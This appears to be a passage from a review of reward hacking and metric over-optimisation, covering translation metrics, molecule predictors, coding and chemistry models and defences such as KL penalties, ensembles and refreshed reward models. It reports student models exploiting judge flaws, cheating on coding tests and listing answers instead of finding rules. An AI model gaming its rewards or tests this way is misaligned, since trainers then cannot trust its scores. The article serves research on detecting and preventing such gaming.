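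The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, warned in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that systems trained with COMET or MetricX would receive artificially high scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar warning about systems that use a metric to select their output. The official rankings rely on human evaluation, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes how professional annotators marked the errors.

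### Molecules that only one predictor likes

Programs that design molecules have the same problem. In 2019, Renz and colleagues tested it in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. They split existing measurements of how molecules affect a drug target into two halves and fitted a predictor to each. A generator then searched for molecules that the first predictor rated as active, while the second was used only as a check. The first predictor's scores kept rising, but the second's did not rise as much. A third predictor, fitted to the same half of the data as the first but from a different random starting point, also gave the new molecules lower scores than the first did, so some of the apparent improvement came from chance effects in the first predictor's training.

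The main cause may be disagreement between predictors rather than the generator. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto argued in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022) that the predictor guiding the search and the predictors checking its results already disagreed about ordinary molecules before the search began. When they used more suitable predictors, both scores rose together. Testing whether two predictors agree on existing molecules is therefore an easy precaution before training a student on either.

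Language models now train on similar scores. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. In some of its reinforcement learning tasks, ether0 had to change a molecule to make it more or less soluble, and a neural network estimated the solubility of each proposed molecule. An independent test would need a predictor fitted to other measurements or, better still, laboratory tests of a few of the molecules.

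Docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, tend to score larger molecules more highly. A student model could easily exploit this known bias by adding atoms, which can raise the score without producing a better drug.

### Can a trainer predict which flaw a student will exploit?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that two measurements made before training are often enough to predict which loopholes the student will find: how often it already produces a certain kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepts that kind of answer. The product of the two, called exposure, determines how many undeserved rewards the student will receive at the start of training.

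Suppose each training step uses 256 rollouts. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the judge misses 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.3% and that the judge misses 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. Checking only how often the judge misses each flaw would wrongly identify the second as the greater risk.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics, with language models judging its answers. The bad answers included a single opening bracket and the words "Thought process:" with no solution. The student exploited flaws in the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone was enough to identify that flaw in six of the 12.

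Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight rollouts, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. A false success therefore has a much larger effect when genuine successes are rare. This may be a particular risk for students that start out weak, as most did in chess and biology.

Lyu and colleagues made exploitation artificially likely in their experiment. The original student almost never produced these answers, so they first fine-tuned it to do so occasionally. Without that fine-tuning, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps. The idea does fit the translation experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which 7.7% of the starting model's translations were already in the wrong language and MetricX could not detect the error.

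In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied student models that wrote computer programs and could cheat on the tests. They predicted when this exploitation would become dominant, which they define as affecting at least half of the rollouts. They trained a simulator on ten training runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, then used it to make predictions for a four-billion-parameter student under eight training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, and the predicted ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking.

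In these runs, the rate of cheating before training did not determine how soon cheating would take over. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of several flaws would become dominant in a given run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different plans, so the two findings are compatible. Presenting easy problems first and sampling more rollouts per problem both led to earlier exploitation. Using the simulator to choose the order of problems let the student train almost twice as long before cheating took over. The method requires a way to detect cheating in the earlier runs, so it can't be used to anticipate a flaw that nobody has noticed.

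### Which defences work?

#### KL penalty and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was about the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

By a rough calculation, the penalty was too small to prevent the wrong-language failure. If 7.7% of a student's answers have a flaw, shifting to only flawed answers requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.077), or about 2.6. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.01, so the penalty for that change would be 0.026, while MetricX scores vary by up to 25 points. A penalty large enough to prevent the change would probably also have prevented most useful learning.

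Early stopping works only if the trainer can tell when quality peaks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a student to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. The student sometimes invented content and ended up worse than one that had only imitated good translations. Its reward rose steadily anyway, so a trainer could not have used the reward to decide when to stop.

#### Several experts and penalties for uncertainty

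In the example with equal spreads of quality and error, averaging four experts with independent errors would raise the share of the gain that is real from 50% to 80%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be only 62%, and no number of experts could raise it above 67%.

Kovacs and colleagues provide good evidence from human raters that combining metrics can help. Their best method ranked the 128 candidate translations by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found its choices significantly better than both ordinary output and translations selected by a single metric. Using ranks also limits the damage from one extreme score. If one expert scores a bad answer at 8 and another correctly scores it at −3, the average of 2.5 would beat the best ordinary answer in most groups of 16. With ranks, the same answer would come first for one expert and last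 for the other, so its average rank would be in the middle.

TranslateGemma was trained with five rewards and still made mistakes with Japanese names, so using several experts doesn't guarantee that any of them will catch a particular error.

A trainer can also treat disagreement between experts as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues extended the experiment by Gao and colleagues by training several reward models and using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n selection, and in reinforcement learning they worked well alongside a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not end it, because the reward models often made the same mistakes.

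#### Correcting or refreshing the expert

Correcting a known flaw in the reward works if the correction checks what the reward missed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to find rules such as "trains with a red car go east". One checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, and the model trained with it increasingly listed the trains one by one instead of stating a rule. The other checker also renamed the trains before testing the answer, which made such a list useless. The model trained with that checker learned to find rules without this shortcut.

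Fixing one flaw may expose another. Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of bad answer in each of four runs, and each time the student exploited a different kind. Liu and colleagues also had to deal with added content after fixing the language problem.

More true labels make an expert harder to exploit. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to better answers, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help. Artificial labels seem less effective for some flaws. Amrhein and Sennrich trained COMET on extra examples with wrong names and numbers, but this did not fully remove its weakness with such errors.

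Which answers the labels cover also matters. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues' reward model could tell GPT-4o's translations from the student's with 99.5% accuracy. That figure applied only to the original student's translations, and training soon changed them. They therefore alternated between training the student and retraining the reward model on the student's latest output. They report better translations, but found they also had to train the reward model to predict BLEU scores to keep the process stable. Their evidence for subtitles is weaker than a human evaluation because GPT-4o both supplied the example translations and served as a judge.

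Gao and colleagues estimated how much refreshing the expert should help. If training covers a total distance d and the trainer refreshes the expert at k equal intervals, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

β · d · log k

Each doubling of the number of refreshes therefore adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of refreshes. It also predicts that refreshes won't reduce the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary random error.

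#### A held-out judge

A held-out judge is useful only if it doesn't share the expert's errors. COMET is a poor check on BLEURT, and xCOMET scores didn't reveal the added content in Liu and colleagues' translations. Language-model judges aren't automatically neutral either. When Pombal and colleagues used the language-model judge Prometheus to select Chinese-to-English translations, the Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

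Language-model judges are nevertheless becoming part of translation systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs, then selected the candidate that won the most comparisons. In their tests on the previous year's competition, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. But a language-model judge from the same family would no longer be independent when evaluating the selected translation.

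Pombal and colleagues suggest correcting a biased metric instead of discarding it. They learn how its scores relate to those of many other metrics on systems that the biased metric did not influence. They then use the other metrics to predict the score it should have given the new system. On the WMT24 test, this ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The method needs no new human ratings, but it can't correct an error that all the metrics share.

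Human raters are still the strongest check on translation quality, but they are too slow to score every rollout. Simple programs can do some of the checking between human evaluations. For instance, a program that compares the numbers in a source text with those in its translation would test one of COMET's known weaknesses with very little compute.
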